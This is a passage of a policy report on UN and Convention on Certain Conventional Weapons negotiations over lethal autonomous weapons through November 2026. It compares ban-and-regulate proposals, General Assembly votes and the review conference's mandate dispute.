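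Charli Carpenter, who had followed the campaign from its beginnings, was less gloomy about the conference than the campaigners were. In World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*, Carpenter argued that activists had gone to Geneva to recruit sympathetic governments and had never expected to persuade the objectors. A visible failure, in Carpenter's view, would help those governments justify leaving the talks, as it had with landmines and cluster munitions. But Carpenter also thought that activists' disputes about what to ban, and why, had made it easier for reluctant states to "drive wedges within the movement".

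Carpenter also predicted that when governments next met about a treaty, "it won't be in Geneva", but the Group met there again in March 2022. That year Norway, which had hosted the talks that banned cluster munitions, joined six other European states in a working paper that suggested a structure for recommendations the Group could adopt by consensus (Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, 2022).

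## The proposal to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest

In 2022, the seven European governments wanted to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. The Campaign had moved towards this two-part approach in late 2019, and the Red Cross had endorsed it in May 2021. Most supporters separate banned from permitted weapons by how much control people keep over them, so which weapons would be banned depends a good deal on what "control" means.

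### Meaningful human control

Article 36, the British group that put the phrase "meaningful human control" to delegates in 2013, preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate", which would let the standard vary with the setting, and to "effective" or "sufficient", which would tie it to results. Human Rights Watch explained in its 2020 outline of a treaty that campaigners preferred "control" to "judgement" or "intervention" because it is stronger, covers both and is already familiar in international law.

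The Campaign's *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) lists what such control might involve. Operators should understand the surroundings in which the weapon will work, know what it might identify as a target, and have enough time to think. The weapon should behave predictably and reliably, give its operators relevant information, and let them intervene after activating it. Commanders can also limit the types of target, the area, the length of the mission, and the time between a person's legal assessment and the strike.

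No item on the list is enough by itself, but one can partly make up for another. For example, sailors under missile attack have no time to deliberate over each shot, but they know what is around their ship and can switch the gun off. The Campaign set no minimum, however, and left the choice of which items a treaty should require to later study and negotiation. A government could therefore accept the phrase and still argue that its own weapons already met the standard.

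Governments also disagreed about whether to require human "control" or human "judgement". The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who studies an area carefully, launches a weapon and then loses contact with it has exercised judgement but has arguably not kept control. The American wording therefore suits weapons that armies want for use where the enemy jams radio links.

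The Group of Experts eventually used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines both nouns with the kind of adjective that Article 36 had tried to avoid. Delegates spent part of their September 2025 session arguing about what the phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The phrase was still in the draft that December.

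### How the Campaign changed its demand

Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch wrote *Key Elements* with her law students at Harvard, and the Campaign adopted it in November 2019. The proposed treaty would cover every weapon whose sensors, rather than a person, determine what it hits. States would have a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, by police as well as by armies. They would prohibit weapons that by their nature escape such control, such as systems too complex for their users to understand, or systems that can change critical settings without a person's permission. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal, but states would have "positive obligations" to take certain steps, which might include making sure that operators understand a weapon before activating it, or confining it to a certain area and time.

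The Campaign could adopt this structure and keep the word "ban". It used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean those that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, so it could still demand a prohibition on them while tolerating a missile-defence gun that selects its own targets under human supervision. Human Rights Watch had made a similar allowance for well-supervised weapons in 2012. The new element was a set of duties for the weapons that would remain legal, which gave campaigners something to negotiate besides where the ban should start.

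Human Rights Watch promoted the same structure in June 2020, arguing that the general duty should apply to the use of force because nobody can foresee every technology that might cause problems. In October it published *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), which drew its models from existing law.

The Campaign was more tentative about weapons that target people. *Key Elements* suggested that a treaty "could" prohibit these even if they operated under meaningful human control, because they reduce a person to data such as weight, heat or sound. The idea came largely from Richard Moyes of Article 36. The Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, later made this prohibition one of its main demands. But in August 2026 it urged governments to open negotiations on the Group's draft, which did not contain the prohibition, because campaigners had decided that a weak text under negotiation was more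 useful than a strong one that governments had not taken up (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

Governments had reached the two-part approach at least as early as the Campaign did, since the Non-Aligned Movement had already asked for both kinds of rule in 2018. The Campaign's change probably helped them by removing the easy objection that a ban would outlaw defences that had protected ships for decades. By August 2021, a majority of the Convention's members agreed on the need for a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

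### The Red Cross proposal

In May 2021 the Red Cross recommended that governments prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon. One was unpredictable weapons, whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other was weapons that apply force against people. It recommended binding limits on the rest:

- They should attack only things that are military by nature.
- Commanders should limit the area, duration and scale of each use.
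- Armies should use them only where civilians are absent.
- People should supervise them and be able to intervene or switch them off in time.

Tanks, missiles and warships are military by nature, but other objects become lawful targets only because of how someone is using them. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon launched while the bus was a lawful target might strike it after it had stopped being one, a risk that does not arise with a tank.

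The Red Cross proposal would achieve many of the same results as the Campaign's, but with rules that are easier to apply. A commander can check whether a target list contains only tanks, or whether a mission lasts less than an hour, without deciding how much control is "meaningful".

### A ship's gun, a Harpy and a quadcopter

A ship's missile-defence gun such as Phalanx would remain legal under the Red Cross proposal, because incoming missiles are military by nature, the gun works close to the ship, and the crew can turn it off. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) gives similar reasons why people can control older defensive systems. The operator is on site, and the target profile (the set of sensor readings that triggers an attack) is fixed and fairly simple. The proposal's limits would still matter in a crowded port or under a busy air route, where something civilian might match the profile.

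Israel's Harpy, an anti-radar loitering munition, is a harder case. Hostile air-defence radars are military by nature, and the Harpy does not look for people. But its operators may launch it without knowing where any radar is, and they cannot always call it off. Under the Red Cross limits, an army could probably use it over open sea or an empty stretch of front, for a shorter time and with a reliable way to call it off. It could not send a Harpy over a city, where the enemy might park a radar next to a hospital. The supervision requirement would reduce the Harpy's usefulness the most, since part of its value is that it needs no radio link that an enemy could jam.

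The Red Cross rule would ban a quadcopter that finds and attacks people on its own, even if it recognised enemy soldiers perfectly or its operator confined it to a trench line with no civilians nearby. The rule also seems to cover a drone that searches for one particular person whom a human has chosen, which the 2019 roadmap by supporters and opponents of a ban would have allowed. A soldier could still steer the quadcopter by video and choose whom to kill, because the drone would then not be selecting targets.

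### Rival drafts after 2021

After the failed review conference, governments put different proposals to the Group. Digital Watch lists binding instruments, a non-binding instrument, clarification of existing duties, prohibitions and regulations based on the law of war, and no further action.

In March 2022 the United States, with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, proposed non-binding principles and good practices. A year later the same governments turned these into draft articles containing "prohibitions and other regulatory measures". The draft resembled the two-part approach, but it prohibited only weapons whose use the law of war already forbade, such as those designed to attack civilians. For other weapons it listed measures that commanders could take, including limits on types of target, duration and area. An army could have kept all three of the weapons described above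 if it aimed the quadcopter at combatants.

A group of mostly Latin American treaty supporters, led by Argentina, wanted a sixth protocol to the Convention. Their draft would have prohibited autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and placed binding limits on the others. It would have allowed the ship's gun. Whether it allowed the Harpy and the quadcopter would have depended on how strictly states interpreted "meaningful". This made the draft less definite than the Red Cross proposal about the weapon that worried campaigners most.

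The European paper came between the two. It proposed banning weapons that work completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, but few armies would want such weapons, since commanders want their orders obeyed. China's July 2022 paper divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but described the unacceptable ones as having five traits together, including being impossible to stop once started and killing indiscriminately. A government could accept either proposal and keep nearly all the weapons it was developing.

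By 2023, almost every serious proposal combined prohibitions on some autonomous weapons with rules for others, so the label "two-part approach" no longer distinguished one proposal from another. They differed over whether the prohibitions would go further than existing law and whether the rules would be legally binding.

### The text of September 2026

The 2023 mandate required the Group to write one set of elements, and its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, spent three years merging these positions into a single "rolling text". In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate from that text. A year later more than 70 states had taken that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Campaign counted 66 members of the Convention among them.

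The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL in the circumstances". This resembles the Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, but the draft applied the test to each use rather than to the weapon itself, so the same system could be illegal in a town and legal in a desert. The draft also told states to refrain from making or acquiring weapons that could not comply with the law at all, except the few they needed for training or developing countermeasures. The draft did not ban weapons that target people.

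The chair's draft report of July 2026 was stronger in some respects. The ICRC welcomed its requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, so that people could find out afterwards how a system had reached a decision. But before the final session opened, the chair had dropped one of the ICRC's main limits, the recommendation that states use autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature.

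A majority of governments supported the draft, but American and Russian delegates proposed late changes and deletions at the session, according to the Reuters report *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). A senior diplomat told Reuters that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States approached at least six other governments for support, which one diplomat took as a sign that it wanted an agreement.

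According to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising the text behind closed doors. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. Taken literally, that requirement would have banned every autonomous weapon, because a weapon is not autonomous if a person reviews each target. The actual wording was probably narrower, but the United States' refusal to accept it is understandable.

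Human Rights Watch also noted that the final report dropped references to the design and development of the weapons, and to explainability and traceability. It found that the report refers to the law of war where earlier versions referred to international law in general, a change that matters mainly for policing. The report still states that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot operate within the rules of armed conflict.

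The definition changed too. The November 2024 draft covered weapons that "identify and/or select" a target (Congressional Research Service, 2025), while the final wording requires a system to be able to identify, select and engage one. But the final wording also links the parts of a system more loosely, so it might cover equipment that the earlier wording left out. EJIL: Talk! gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, which can fire without the station. The chair told delegates that the two versions meant the same thing.

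The table shows what each proposal would have meant for the three weapons.

| Proposal | Ship's missile defence | Anti-radar loitering munition | Quadcopter that hunts people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Campaign, 2019** | Legal, with duties | Legal only under meaningful control | Possibly forbidden |
| **Red Cross, 2021** | Legal, supervised | Legal within tight limits | Forbidden |
| **Argentina's group, from 2022** | Legal, with duties | Legal only under meaningful control | Legal only under meaningful control |
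| **American-led draft, 2023** | Legal | Legal | Legal against combatants |
| **Group of Experts, September 2026** | Legal | Legal if it can comply with the law of war | Legal against combatants if it can comply |

Treaty supporters did not reject the weakened text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that it fell short of the progress made in the talks but was still a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. However, most of the governments that said they were ready to negotiate had said so before the final cuts, and it is unclear whether all of them wanted a treaty based on the remaining text.

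### Weapons that target people

The dispute over content has narrowed since 2013. Hardly anyone in the talks now wants to outlaw missile defence, and the United States has backed a draft that lists limits on target, time and area as useful measures. Russia has accepted a text that mentions human control. But governments agreed most easily on weapons that nobody wanted to give up or that nobody wanted to build, and they remain far apart on the quadcopter.

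In August 2026 the Red Cross proposed adding a paragraph that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. It borrowed the quoted phrase from the Ottawa treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The second criterion would probably also cover a weapon that looks for rifles, which the 2019 roadmap listed as a possible exemption.

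The Red Cross gave practical reasons, saying it was hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawful killing. Even where there are no civilians, some soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender, and attacking them is illegal. Police forces, armed groups and terrorists might also acquire the weapons.

Defenders of the weapons can answer some of these objections. Human drone pilots also miss attempts to surrender, and engineers might teach a machine to recognise them. An army that is short of soldiers and fighting infantry under heavy jamming has an obvious use for a drone that can attack people without a radio link. The argument about the spread of the weapons, which is essentially Russell's argument about cheap mass killing, is harder to answer because it does not depend on how well a responsible army would use them.

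Rosert and Sauer, who advised campaigners to argue from human dignity, make the moral case in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*. They point out that campaigners who talk only about civilians imply that machines may kill soldiers freely. They warn that this could lead governments to do no more than restrict the weapons to areas without civilians. They answer the objection that a dead soldier does not care who pulled the trigger by arguing that being killed by something with no conception of a human life reduces a person to a data point. They also argue that a society in which nobody carries the moral burden of killing risks losing touch with basic humanitarian norms. Critics say that "dignity" has no agreed definition. Rosert and Sauer reply that "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" have none either, and the law of war relies on both.

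The dignity argument does not fit the Red Cross rule exactly. Under the rule, a machine could destroy a tank with four people inside but could not shoot the soldier walking next to it, although no person would have considered any of the five as an individual. The rule makes more sense as a way of managing error and misuse. A sensor can tell a tank from a bus more reliably than it can tell a fighter from a farmer, and an anti-tank weapon is less useful to an assassin. Ban advocates who rely on dignity alone would also have to object to the strike on the tank, which would revive much of the opposition the two-part approach was meant to avoid.

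UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that machines must not cross. But according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, his formal recommendation in 2023 was for a treaty by 2026 banning weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used lawfully. Such a treaty might allow a weapon that targets people under close supervision. So even treaty supporters agree less about banning autonomous weapons that target people than the campaign literature suggests.

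### "Ban or bust"

In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Alexander Blanchard of SIPRI argues that the dispute over whether to have a treaty has hidden much of this detail. He says governments privately differ on how restrictive the rules should be, whether they should cover human rights and security as well as the law of war, and whether binding treaties, political commitments or continued dialogue would do most to change behaviour. Some think a modest agreement would use up the chance for a better one, while others see even a voluntary text as a step towards law. UN meetings reduce these questions to whether to have a treaty, because speaking slots are short and countries are guarded about their positions.

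Blanchard does not claim that a more open discussion would produce agreement. States might find that they agree on more than they realise, or that they have so many separate concerns that no proposal can attract enough states. The September text gives some support to the first possibility, since governments that had refused for years to define the weapons agreed on a definition and a common set of elements. But the dispute seems to have been about more than legal form, because the United States and Russia fought over single words on the last day of the session even though the mandate had expressly left the text's status open.

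Leaving the legal form of the text open kept the United States and Russia in the talks and gave them good reason to weaken the content, because the text might become a treaty. American lawyers had to read "predictable" as a word that might one day bind their armed forces. If everyone had known that the elements would stay voluntary, the United States might have accepted more of them. Russia would have been less likely to, because it has opposed political measures as well as binding ones. The review conference of November 2026 left the legal form open for another two years.

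## Voluntary declarations and General Assembly votes, 2023 to 2026

While the Group of Experts worked on its text in Geneva, supporters and opponents of a treaty looked for backing elsewhere. On 15 and 16 February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea held a summit in The Hague on the responsible use of military AI, where the United States presented a declaration of voluntary good practice. A week later, officials from nearly every country in Latin America and the Caribbean met in Belén, Costa Rica, and called for "the urgent negotiation of an international legally-binding instrument". Klare (2023), in *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons*, thought the dispute might end with some states adopting voluntary rules and others making a treaty outside the Convention, possibly through the General Assembly.

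### The American declaration and the summits

Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the summit in The Hague that AI would make attacks more precise and so help to protect civilians, if armies used it safely. The declaration she released there drew on the Pentagon's directive. It asked states to follow good practice when they design, test and field military AI, to comply with the law of war, and to "minimize unintended bias". The State Department published the final version in November 2023 as the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under it, armies should use AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control", train their operators, keep testing systems throughout their working lives, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The drafters removed the February draft's commitment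 to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

The declaration does not forbid any weapon. A government could use a ship's missile-defence gun, Israel's Harpy or a quadcopter that hunts people and still comply, as long as it had tested the weapon properly and obeyed the law of war. Nobody checks whether governments keep their promises. More than 50 governments had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, most of them American allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. India did not endorse it, and neither did China or Russia, so it did not restrain the rivals that American planners worry about most.

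But the declaration applies to all military uses of AI, so it covers some things that a treaty from Geneva might miss. SIPRI's researchers point out that the Group's draft definition left out software that recommends targets to human officers, such as the systems Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. An officer may approve whatever the software suggests, as Peter Asaro had worried, but the weapon that follows the officer's order is not autonomous.

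The summits had the same wide scope and could not make law. In The Hague, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, signed a short "call to action". At the next summit, in South Korea in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

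By then the Trump administration had turned against much of this diplomacy. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea had taken the subject of their summits to the General Assembly in a resolution on AI in the military domain, and the United States had voted for it. In November 2025 the United States voted against a similar resolution, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The main practical step in the 2025 resolution was to arrange three days of talks in 2026. According to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), American diplomats objected that it could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology.

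In 2021 and 2023 American officials offered voluntary commitments as an alternative to a treaty. The United States has not formally given up that position, and its delegates still spoke in favour of voluntary norms at the review conference of November 2026. But by then it had voted against the UN talks on military AI and declined to sign the latest summit's text. Its allies are left with a voluntary approach that the United States, the main sponsor, hardly supports.

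### A treaty by 2026

Treaty supporters had turned to the General Assembly before the United States issued its declaration. In October 2022, 70 states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all 193 UN members. After the Belén meeting, governments held further conferences in Luxembourg and in Trinidad and Tobago, and planned another in the Philippines. By autumn 2023, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 100 states had declared support for negotiating new international law.

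In July 2023, in his policy paper *New Agenda for Peace*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 that would contain both prohibitions and regulations. He repeated the request that October in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The deadline had no legal force, but a review conference was due the same year, so campaigners could work toward the same date in both New York and Geneva.

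The First Committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to report on governments' views and to invite views from the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry. Even this mild request met resistance. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that delegates held 11 votes on parts of the text before approving the whole.

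Austria tried to turn this support into negotiations. On 29 and 30 April 2024 it hosted a conference in Vienna, which drew more than a thousand people and officials from 144 countries. The Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, said this was "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation". In his closing summary, he reported a "strong convergence" on the two-part approach of prohibiting weapons that cannot be used lawfully or are ethically unacceptable, and regulating the rest.

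Delegates disagreed about where to write such rules. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*, lists Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, Pakistan, South Africa and Switzerland among the supporters of treaty negotiations. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, called the Convention "a dead end" and wanted the General Assembly to take over. Australia, Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan, Türkiye and the United States said Geneva was still the right forum. The Vienna conference therefore ended with a chair's summary but no mandate, and nobody launched a separate process like the one Canada had started for landmines.

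Austria went back to the General Assembly instead, and on 2 December 2024 the Assembly called for informal consultations in New York. Officials from 96 countries attended them on 12 and 13 May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). States outside the Convention could take part on equal terms and no government had a veto, but the participants had no power to negotiate.

The 2025 resolution was weaker. Austria and 30 co-sponsors asked only for "further exchanges" rather than more consultations. Their text, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), also called on the Convention's members to finish the Group's draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called this "extremely disappointing" but recognised that the sponsors wanted to support the Group of Experts without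 prejudging its results.

Guterres and Spoljaric appealed again in August 2026, and *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, 2026) quoted the warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". By November Guterres was asking for less, urging states in a video message to the review conference to move towards negotiating a binding instrument (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). He had wanted a finished treaty in 2026, but the conference left the legal form open, so the year will end without a mandate to negotiate one.

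### How governments voted

The First Committee votes on each resolution in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually confirms the result in December. The table gives votes in favour, against and abstaining. The four countries' positions are from the full Assembly votes, and a dash marks an unconfirmed figure or position.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | United States | Russia | China | India |
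|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Yes | No | Abstained | No |
| **2024** | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Yes | No | Abstained | Abstained |
| **2025** | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | No | No | Abstained | Apparently yes |
| **2026** | 163 in favour | – | – | – | – | – |

The October 2026 figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. India's 2025 vote is inferred from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), which names the states that opposed the resolution or abstained. India is on neither list, so it either voted yes or did not vote.

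Support has been high and roughly constant, with between 156 and 164 states voting in favour in the committee. Human Rights Watch (2024) welcomed a "record number" of votes in December 2024, when the total in favour in the full Assembly rose to 166 from 152 a year earlier. Absences in 2023 probably explain most of that increase, since only 167 states voted on 22 December 2023, ten fewer than in the committee seven weeks before.

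Governments could also vote yes without supporting a treaty. The United States and Britain did so in 2024, when both preferred voluntary rules. The resolutions asked for reports, talks and the completion of work already under way in Geneva, which a government could accept without committing itself to anything. The votes show that few governments wanted to be seen opposing the resolutions, but they are poor evidence of how many would sign a treaty. The Campaign's count of 98 Convention members at least open to negotiating one is a better guide.

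### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, while the review conference was meeting in Geneva. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes several versions of the agreement, including that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

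If the rule covered every military decision, it might forbid any weapon that selects its own targets. If it covered only the launch of major operations, an officer could comply while ordering a thousand drones to hunt people across a city, because a human had launched the attack. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

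According to Voice of America, the agreement appeared in none of the written statements released after the talks. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported that China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but this general principle does not mention military decisions. Two years earlier, Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments had put that in writing.

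An oral understanding between the two strongest military powers in AI could still be worth more than a resolution that neither supports, if their armed forces act on it. It would also be easy to abandon, since there is no text to hold them to. American policy on human control has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 the United States, along with Britain, France and Russia, voted against a General Assembly resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The Trump administration seems willing to endorse human control in a conversation between presidents but not in a UN text, which suggests that it objects to the forum at least as much as to the idea.

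### Whether the two efforts helped or hindered each other

There is little sign that endorsing the American declaration made governments less willing to support a treaty. Germany had promoted a voluntary declaration since 2017 and endorsed the American one, yet it supported treaty negotiations in Vienna. Belgium also endorsed the declaration and then co-sponsored the 2025 resolution. Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan remained opposed to moving the talks out of Geneva, but they had joined the United States in proposing non-binding principles there in 2022, before the declaration came out. The declaration therefore did not create their position, though it may have made it more comfortable.

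The governments that changed their votes seem to have had other reasons. The change of president most likely explains the American shift. In 2024 the United States supported a resolution that set up new talks, and in 2025 it opposed one that set up none and that acknowledged, as American diplomats had long argued, that the technology could help to protect civilians. The 2025 text did look forward to negotiations, which may have been part of the American objection. But the United States also voted that day against the resolution on military AI, which was about sharing views.

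Argentina's position changed in a similar way. It led the group of states that proposed a new binding protocol in Geneva in 2022, and it voted yes in 2024. In 2025, under President Javier Milei, a close ally of Trump, it abstained on both resolutions. The United States and Argentina each withdrew support from the treaty resolution and the military AI resolution at the same time, rather than leaving one approach for the other.

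Several other governments seem to have cared mainly about where the talks were held. The voting record in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) shows that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained when the Assembly created the New York consultations. None of the six had opposed the 2023 resolution or abstained on it. In 2025, when the text directed states back to Geneva, Poland was the only one of them to abstain. India voted no in 2023, abstained in 2024 and apparently voted yes in 2025. But Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026) lists it with the United States, Russia and Israel as an opponent of binding rules in November 2026.

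The change in the text explains their votes better than the threat of war does. Most of Russia's neighbours on that list are preparing for war or fighting one, and that alone might have made them more cautious about limiting weapons. But five of the six stopped abstaining in December 2025, when the danger had not passed. SIPRI's researchers had found the same preference in Geneva, where participating states argued that the Group of Experts should finish its mandate before anyone started a parallel process.

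The resolutions probably helped the Geneva talks at first. On 17 November 2023, sixteen days after the First Committee's first vote, the Convention's members gave the Group its mandate to write the elements of an instrument, which was more than they had agreed to in 2021. Governments that valued their veto had a reason to keep the Geneva talks productive once 164 states had shown they would discuss the subject elsewhere. The timing is only circumstantial evidence. Human Rights Watch also pointed out that the new mandate did not commit anyone to negotiating a treaty.

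The Geneva talks later held back treaty supporters in New York. The sponsors of the 2025 resolution gave up the consultations they had won a year earlier, partly because the Group was making progress and its mandate would end in 2026. That was reasonable at the time, since insisting on more consultations might have lost them the votes of India and the eastern Europeans, and the Group did agree on a text. But the review conference then gave the Group two more years, so governments that prefer Geneva can use the same argument for waiting until late 2028.

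## The November 2026 review conference

The Group of Experts' mandate to write elements ended in 2026, so the Convention's 128 members had to decide at their seventh review conference what the Group should do next. They met in Geneva on Monday 16 November, with the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presiding, and planned to finish by Friday. In September they had agreed on a definition and a common text. None of the main proposals before the conference would have banned all autonomous weapons. Governments argued about whether the Group should start negotiating and whether the result should be legally binding.

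### The proposed mandates

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted the most ambitious proposal in October. They wanted the Group to negotiate a new protocol in 25 days of meetings in 2027 and hand over a draft that year. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, points out that the seven did not specify any prohibitions and asked negotiators to build on the September elements. Løvold covered the talks for Spoiler Alert, a newsletter published by the advocacy group Lex International.

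Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee that handled the mandate, proposed a slower version on 23 October. It would have given the Group fifteen negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028 to complete a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The United States wanted a voluntary text and more time. In a working paper dated 4 November, it asked for a five-year mandate, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese report based on the conference documents, describes the American arguments. Officials said that governments could revise a non-binding text as technology changed, and could apply it at once without waiting for ratification. They repeated the argument that autonomy can reduce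 the danger to civilians, and said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The points about revision and ratification concern legal form, and would count against a treaty on any fast-changing technology. The claim that no new limits are needed also counts against a voluntary text with strict content.

Britain, France and Germany took a middle position. They favoured negotiating but wanted to leave the legal form of the outcome open, an approach governments could support whether they hoped for a treaty or a political declaration.

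| | What the Group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven states** | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| **Schialer (Peru)** | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| **United States** | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| **Adopted** | An instrument of undecided legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The Campaign wanted a protocol within one year. Before the conference, it said that a mandate for anything less than a protocol, or with no specified outcome, would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". Members adopted roughly that kind of mandate, and no treaty supporter blocked it.

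### Russia's objection to the observers

Before delegates could discuss any of this, Russia refused to approve the agenda because of a complaint about the European Union that had little to do with autonomous weapons. A Russian representative said the EU had "continued to abuse its status as an observer". The EU has attended the Convention's meetings as an observer since the first review conference in 1995, and in recent years has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine.

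*Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the dispute began the week before. On 12 and 13 November members held two annual meetings, one on explosive remnants of war and one on mines and booby traps. Russia said it would accept the agendas only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any member state complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole slot would end. Ireland, which held the EU Council presidency, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany objected that one delegation would be taking over the president's powers. Britain, Panama and the United States also objected to the conditions. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda.

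Russia raised the same objection when the review conference opened on 16 November. A similar problem arose in 2024, when members of the Convention could not confirm their rules of procedure. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, they carried on informally after several hours of private consultations. Niger complained then that, as a country affected by the weapons the Convention covers, it had hoped to discuss substance.

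The 2026 conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure. Delegates still worked on the mandate, partly behind closed doors, but they could not formally review how the Convention and its existing protocols were working, which is the purpose of a review conference. They also dropped the opening part of the final declaration because they could not agree on it. The next review conference is due in 2031. Countries with mines and unexploded shells on their territory therefore lost out because of a dispute about Ukraine. The final document does not name the government that caused the dispute.

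Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the Convention has "gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement".

### Ninety-eight states and 163 votes

Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published its tally of governments' positions under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But Jurist describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to negotiating a binding instrument", so the total also includes governments that had only said they would take part in talks.

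The Campaign compiles such figures by monitoring what governments say. Its August count covered only states ready to negotiate from the Group's draft, while its November count covered support for a binding instrument in general. The rise from 66 members to 98 therefore does not necessarily mean that some thirty governments changed their minds in three months. The rise is consistent with what Løvold saw in Geneva, where a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

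The 163 votes in the General Assembly's First Committee that October are a looser measure of support. The Assembly has about 65 more members than the Convention, and the resolution asked them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", without specifying a binding one. Each delegation also had to record a position in a formal vote or stay away, whereas the Campaign had to interpret statements, and some governments make none.

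Even if a few of the 98 were doubtful, treaty supporters had a comfortable majority in a forum where a majority cannot decide anything.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

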